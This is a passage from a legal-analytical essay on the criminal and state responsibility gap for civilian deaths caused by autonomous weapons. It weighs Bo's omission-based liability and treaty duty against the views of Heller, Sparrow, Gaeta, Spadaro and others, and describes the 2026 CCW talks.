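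Courts might then convict the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Her requirement of capacity protects the operator with two seconds' warning only if judges find out how much time and information the operator had, and the army may hold the only records.

The officer who gave her a dozen weapons to watch looks more blameworthy. Bo's proposed treaty might have required him to ensure that she could intervene, but breaching that duty would not by itself make him a war criminal. Unless legislators made the breach a separate offence, a prosecutor would still have to show that his decision led to the deaths and that he had the required state of mind about them.

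Human control also does little to help hold an operator responsible if they had plenty of time to stop the attack but trusted the weapon and honestly mistook the bus for a tank. Bo says that omissions make the mental element "less cumbersome" to assess, but not that prosecutors can do without it. She describes the result as "a partial closing of the responsibility gap".

### Why Bo does not start with the commander

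Bo starts with direct liability rather than command responsibility, because courts have so far applied command responsibility only where human subordinates committed the crimes. Command responsibility may seem a more natural solution because it already covers omissions and has a lower mental threshold than the crime of attacking civilians. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he "should have known" that his forces were committing crimes.

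Alessandra Spadaro, who worked on the same Geneva project as Bo, defends this view at length in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), arguing that only a person can be a subordinate. In the *Bemba* case, ICC judges listed signs that a commander has effective control over his forces, such as the power to give orders and get them obeyed, to promote and discipline people, and to start investigations. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think a commander's relationship to an AWS resembles this, since he can withdraw the weapon, replace it, or limit it to a certain area, target or period. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon they have, yet nobody proposes to treat the others as subordinates. Commanders also keep soldiers within the law by training them, which assumes common sense and a basic morality, and by threatening to punish them, but neither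 method works on a machine.

Her second objection, which Human Rights Watch also made, is that a weapon cannot commit a complete crime, so the commander has nothing to answer for. Treating the human operator, rather than the weapon, as the commander's subordinate solves only part of the problem. If the operator honestly believed that the bus was a tank, she committed no crime for which her commander could answer. Under Bo's approach, though, an operator who knowingly let the attack continue could be guilty, and her commander may then be liable for failing to prevent or punish what she did.

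Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would rather have judges adapt the doctrine. They use the war in Gaza as a case study and propose that courts recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators", which they prefer to strict liability. Spadaro's objections concern the doctrine as it stands, so judges could avoid them by changing it. But the judges would have to explain how software can commit a crime without a guilty mind, or convict commanders when no subordinate has committed a crime. Bo's remedy requires neither, because the supervisor is liable for her own failure to stop the attack. Spadaro still finds command responsibility useful for working out what superiors must do to prevent war crimes.

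### When programmers have enough control

The people who built the weapon may have had more influence over the attack on the bus than an operator with two seconds to react. Bo (2022) examines the criminal responsibility of people who program autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in *Are programmers in or ‘out of’ control?* In her reply to Heller, she describes control as spread over a weapon's whole life. Programmers set its basic parameters, and whoever selects and codes the target profiles decides in advance what it will recognise as a tank.

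Her 2020 post ties direct liability to whether a person could foresee the harm and influence the chain of events that led to it. In the 2025 reply, she likewise expects causation to depend on what the developer, as well as the user, could foresee. By this standard, a programmer has enough control if he learns that the tank profile also matches long buses, could correct it, and releases it unchanged. He has much less control if the weapon kept learning after delivery and acquired the error in the field.

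Years may pass between the programming and the attack, and other people make decisions in between. Courts often deal with such gaps by asking whether a later event broke the chain of causation. If the programmer warned the army about buses and a commander used the weapon on a busy road anyway, the commander's decision might break the chain. Bo adds that some AI methods are so opaque that a court may be unable to apply a causation test. Even a programmer who had enough control would be guilty of a war crime only if he also had the required state of mind. Bo also asks, but does not answer, when the people who review the legality of new weapons could be liable.

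### Where the treaty talks stand

States have not adopted the duty Bo proposes. They discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. On 21 November 2026 the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

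States have made more progress on what the rules might contain. An expert group under the convention, the CCW GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting possible elements. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) included a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The drafters also wrote that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added, much as Bo does, that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

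The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations transcript of a later meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to keep provisions on all four qualities.

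Bo's remedy depends on much of what they removed. Programmers have the most control during design and development. An operator is more likely to recognise that an attack is going wrong if she can predict and understand what the weapon does. A court can more easily establish whether she had time to stop the attack if the weapon leaves a traceable record.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Bo does not ask for constant control either, since she accepts a supervisor who can step in. But she wants an additional obligation, and on Turkey's reading the experts' report does not contain one.

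## Whether the gap is inherent, tolerable or for criminal law to close

If states never accept that obligation, some armies will probably use autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Bo largely agrees with Sparrow and Human Rights Watch about those weapons. According to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a summary of her 2023 article, nobody is accountable for the attack on the bus if humans cannot control the weapon. Unlike them, she denies that states have to use such weapons.

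### Whether the gap is built into the weapons

The idea of a responsibility gap is older than the debate about weapons. Gaeta credits it to Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 about machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Such machines are bound to make mistakes that nobody can trace to a developer or user. Society could either use them and accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm, or give them up along with their benefits. Sparrow and Human Rights Watch would give up autonomous weapons, while Bo would keep the ones that a human can understand and stop.

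Bo does not present this as an answer to Sparrow or Human Rights Watch. Her 2025 reply to Heller cites neither *Killer Robots* nor *Mind the Gap*, so readers have to reconstruct the disagreement from the separate texts. Much of it arises because they discuss different weapons. Sparrow writes about a bomber that acts for reasons of its own, and Human Rights Watch about weapons with too little supervision to make a practical difference. Bo's 2021 article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, concerns semi-autonomous weapons and software that helps people choose targets. The 2023 journal issue she edited with Gaeta is broader. Gaeta and Bo explain that it mostly discusses software of that kind and weapons that use AI to detect, track and engage targets, some of which can operate without any input from the operator. Only the weapons that can operate without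 this input are clearly what Human Rights Watch had in mind.

There is still disagreement about supervised weapons. Sparrow doubts that a pilot is to blame for trusting a wrong label on his screen. Bo gives that doubt some support by conceding that even a lower mental threshold would usually not be met, a concession the Asser Institute also reports. Part of the gap would therefore remain even with both of her reforms, the lower threshold and the treaty duty. Her claim makes more sense if it means that states can shrink the gap rather than eliminate it.

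Others reject Sparrow's argument more completely than Bo does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, denies that the weapon makes a choice, because it follows targeting rules that people gave it before launch. On this view, the decision to kill is a human one even when nobody could foresee the result. If Heller is right, Sparrow loses his reason for excusing the officer, but that would not be enough to convict the officer of a crime, who may have decided to attack without any idea that the weapon would mistake a bus for a tank.

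### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that no human will be criminally responsible for some of the civilian deaths autonomous weapons cause. He thinks this counts against the weapons only if they make the gap larger than it is when states use only human soldiers.

Human soldiers already kill many civilians without committing a crime. Heller gives the example of a soldier who fires at a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank. The soldier is not guilty of a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. A bombardier is not guilty if unexpected wind carries his bombs from a military base into a civilian area. The same is true of a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot and learns that dozens of civilians arrived while it was in flight. Their commanders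 are not guilty either, since no subordinate committed a crime.

Heller also thinks critics exaggerate how often autonomy will protect the guilty. They worry that so many people help build and use a weapon that each can blame the others. He replies that a court needs only one guilty person, and that it is more likely to find one when more people are involved. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the problem, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

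Gaeta's work suggests that this conviction would be harder to get than Heller assumes. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind. Gaeta concludes that in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes when the system fails. Bo disagrees because she thinks programmers keep some control over a weapon while others are using it.

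Heller's argument about commanders is stronger. In the Naser Orić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a prosecutor need not name the subordinates who committed a crime, as long as they belonged to a group under the commander's control. So an army could not protect a commander just by making it hard to tell which of his operators was at fault. Heller adds that an operator can hardly plead ignorance if she keeps using a weapon that has already behaved unpredictably, though Kwik's argument about users who avoid finding out applies here too.

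The remaining errors are those that nobody foresaw. Heller expects machines eventually to make fewer of them than people do, because people in combat are tired, frightened and biased. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. These figures show that human soldiers could do much better, but not that a machine would do better in the same places.

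Even if machines do better, whether the gap shrinks depends on how it is measured. Suppose that human crews wrongly strike 100 civilian vehicles in a war, and that courts have grounds to convict someone for 20 of those strikes. With autonomous weapons, the same army wrongly strikes 50, and courts have grounds to convict someone for 5. The number of strikes for which no one can be convicted has fallen from 80 to 45, so the gap has shrunk in the sense that interests Heller. But the chance that a bereaved family will see anyone convicted has halved, from one in five to one in ten.

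Heller can disregard the families' odds because he values accountability mainly for deterring soldiers from committing war crimes. Sparrow thinks that someone who kills owes it to the victim to answer for the decision, even if fewer people die overall. Human Rights Watch values deterrence too, but it also values retribution, which concerns the victims of the strikes that do happen.

An average error rate can also hide how the errors are distributed. Gaeta cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. Where one tired crew might mistake a bus for a tank, a whole fleet with the same flaw could make that mistake around the same time.

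### Bo's reply

Bo agrees with Heller that human decisions are flawed and that a responsibility gap already exists. In her 2025 reply, she argues that the gap in human warfare cannot be cleanly compared with the gap in warfare that uses autonomous weapons, and that it would be a poor standard even if it could.

Her main reason is that people and machines make mistakes together. A targeting system may treat someone who regularly changes his phone number as a likely combatant if other indicators point the same way. People built that assumption into the system and labelled its training data, and another person may approve the strike. If the man turns out to be a civilian, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical. Bo borrows from Kwik the idea of a "forced error", a mistake by a person that earlier features of the system made inevitable.

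Bo draws much of her evidence from decision-support systems, especially Lavender and a second Israeli system, the Gospel. Such software works much like an autonomous weapon until the moment of attack, since it matches sensor data against target profiles, and an army could later remove the human and let it attack alone. Bo thinks these systems have even more potential for error than an autonomous weapon because they produce so many targets so quickly. But the reported figure of 20 seconds per Lavender target measures only how long people spent checking. It does not show how often they or the software were wrong, or whether the accountability gap was larger than it would have been without Lavender.

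Bo also argues that the data for Heller's comparison do not exist. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and a weapon's accuracy on a test sample may poorly predict its accuracy on the next battlefield. This is a good objection to any confident claim that machines will narrow the gap, but it applies equally to the claim that they will widen it.

Heller's comparison can still be made despite the point about teams. One can compare an army that uses AI with the same army before it adopted AI, rather than a machine with a soldier, and count the mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible in each case. That would be difficult, but Bo gives no reason to think it would be meaningless.

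Her remaining argument is moral. She says people could change the causes of the present impunity, which include a legal framework aimed mainly at intended harm and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The person who prepared the target may feel the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes he acted on good information. AI adds more people and steps to this process. Bo asks whether armies use the word "mistake" to hide systemic failures.

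Heller could accept all of this. He argues that the gap is no reason to prohibit autonomous weapons, but he could still want courts to punish careless targeting of every kind. Bo's objection to complacency about existing law is persuasive, but it does not show that autonomous weapons make the problem worse.

Bo's earlier argument that autonomy may worsen existing gaps comes closer to showing it. A gunner who sees through his sight that the vehicle might be a bus knows he is taking a risk. A supervisor who has learned to trust the weapon may look at the same vehicle on a screen and see no risk. The deaths are the same, but only the gunner could be guilty of recklessness. If this happens often, a smaller share of errors will be punishable, and the total gap will grow unless the weapons make far fewer errors. That would meet Heller's test, though nobody has the data to tell whether it is true.

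### Heller's rejoinder

Heller (2025) ended the exchange with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says that some states, such as Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, whatever richer armies do with human-machine teams. He also cites psychological studies of decision-making and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and complains that Bo gives no reason to distrust them. He does not address her argument about accountability.

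He concedes, in Bo's favour, that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers in the situation at hand. If the data are as poor as she says, few states could show this now.

Heller also accuses his critics of treating humans as inherently superior to machines. This may be true of some opponents of autonomous weapons, but it fits Bo poorly, since she doubts that the people approving Lavender's targets contributed much.

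His remarks on human-machine teams show a deeper disagreement. He argues that automation bias is a problem only when the machine is wrong, and that people can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. He therefore wants humans in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapons. In the 2023 article he had already preferred what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" to meaningful human control. With certification, people would check before launch, when they are under less pressure, that the target is lawful and that the weapon can carry out the mission.

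Under that system, the operator in the bus case would have finished her job before the bus appeared. If she had certified the weapon carefully, nobody could be convicted under Bo's theory of omissions, because nobody would have had both the duty and the ability to stop the attack. Heller can accept this if fewer civilians die. Bo wants a supervisor partly so that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and she does not say what she would recommend if a weapon were safer without one.

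### Which parts of criminal law need rethinking

Bo would address existing impunity by reconsidering the basic requirements of a war crime (conduct, mental element and causation). She expects the mental element to depend less on direct intent and more on whether the accused knew of the risk.

On conduct, Bo asks who launches an attack when an autonomous weapon plays a part in it, and cites Gaeta as a source of the doubt. Gaeta raises the question but also answers it. She separates the act, which is launching or directing an attack, from the circumstances that make it a crime, such as the fact that the people attacked were civilians. If an operator sends the weapon to attack a tank and it hits civilians by mistake, the operator has still performed the act. The weapon's error changed who the victims were, just as a defect in an ordinary missile might. The official definitions of crimes that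 the ICC applies list the attack and its object as separate elements, which supports Gaeta's reading.

So the concept of conduct needs less rethinking than Bo's reply suggests, at least for the person who launches the weapon. The main difficulty is what that person knew about the victims. Gaeta thinks it is hasty to assume that a weapon's error is always unintended in the legal sense, because the user may have launched it knowing that it had made such errors before.

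### The danger of blaming whoever is nearest

Bo fears that courts will blame operators as people have blamed pilots after accidents with automated aircraft, and she sees the same tendency in some self-driving car cases. Gaeta describes a case that shows why this is tempting. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and hit another car, killing two people, and a court convicted the Tesla's driver. The verdict may well have been fair, because Autopilot requires the driver to stay alert. But in 2023 the US road safety regulator pressed Tesla to change the system so that drivers would pay attention, which suggests its design was also part of the problem.

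Bo's own proposals could make this worse. In the 2025 reply she asks whether courts will "misplace responsibility on operators" for taking known and unjustifiable risks. Taking such a risk is recklessness, which she wanted the ICC to punish in her 2021 article, and she cites that article in the same passage. She presumably still considers a reckless operator guilty, but thinks a court should also look beyond the operator when others had more control. But she does not explain how a court should divide the blame, and if Gaeta's objection about peacetime work is right, a court could not hold many programmers liable.

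### Alternatives to expanding liability

The criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend puts more weight on regulation. His article in the 2023 journal issue is about whether the law could or should punish the weapons themselves. In their introduction, Gaeta and Bo conclude from his article and Spadaro's that the focus should be on regulating how people develop and use the technology. Rules on testing and supervision can prevent deaths, and they can bind a weapon's designers years before anyone operates it.

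Bo's position is close to this view. She signed that introduction, and her proposed treaty duty is a form of regulation. But she also wants criminal liability, so that someone who ignores a duty to stop an attack can be punished for the resulting deaths. Regulation alone would leave reckless operators to military discipline unless the rules carried their own penalties.

Coco suggests that legislators consider liability for negligence, which could take the form of an offence of negligent deployment. This would shift attention from the operator to whoever decided to use the weapon. In the bus case, a prosecutor could charge the officer who gave the operator a dozen weapons to watch, without proving that the officer foresaw the attack or accepted that civilians might die.

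Such an offence would give Bo's scheme the separate penalty it lacks for failing to ensure human control. It would also describe the officer's fault more accurately than a charge of attacking civilians. Defining negligence would be the hard part. A court would need a standard for how much testing is enough and how many weapons one person can watch, and armies have little experience on which to base one. Some victims might also feel that a conviction for negligence understates what happened to them.

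State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person. Members of the armed forces are organs of the state, so Gaeta argues that their attacks are attributable to the state whatever weapon they use. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its forces and requires it to pay compensation if the case demands. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin sees a difficulty when nobody can intervene after launch, because the link between human conduct and the violation becomes too weak. She would solve it by treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that the law attributes conduct to a state by legal rules and does not require proof that a person caused the violation. She fears that if it did, governments would escape responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain.

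State responsibility still requires a violation. Abhimanyu Jain, who worked on the same Geneva project, argues that a state does not break the rule against attacking civilians if it hits them through an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta and Bo are unconvinced because the wording of the rule contains no such exception. If Jain is right, the attack on the bus might be lawful, and the passengers' families would have no claim against the state for breaking that rule.

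Bo and her colleagues at SIPRI treat state and individual responsibility as complementary. A state can compensate families even when nobody had a guilty mind, but it can also pay without identifying an officer who knowingly fielded a faulty weapon. Cases against states and individuals both need evidence. Digital logs could show what the weapon detected and when the operator could have intervened, but Gaeta notes that international law places no precise obligation on states to disclose how they conduct attacks.
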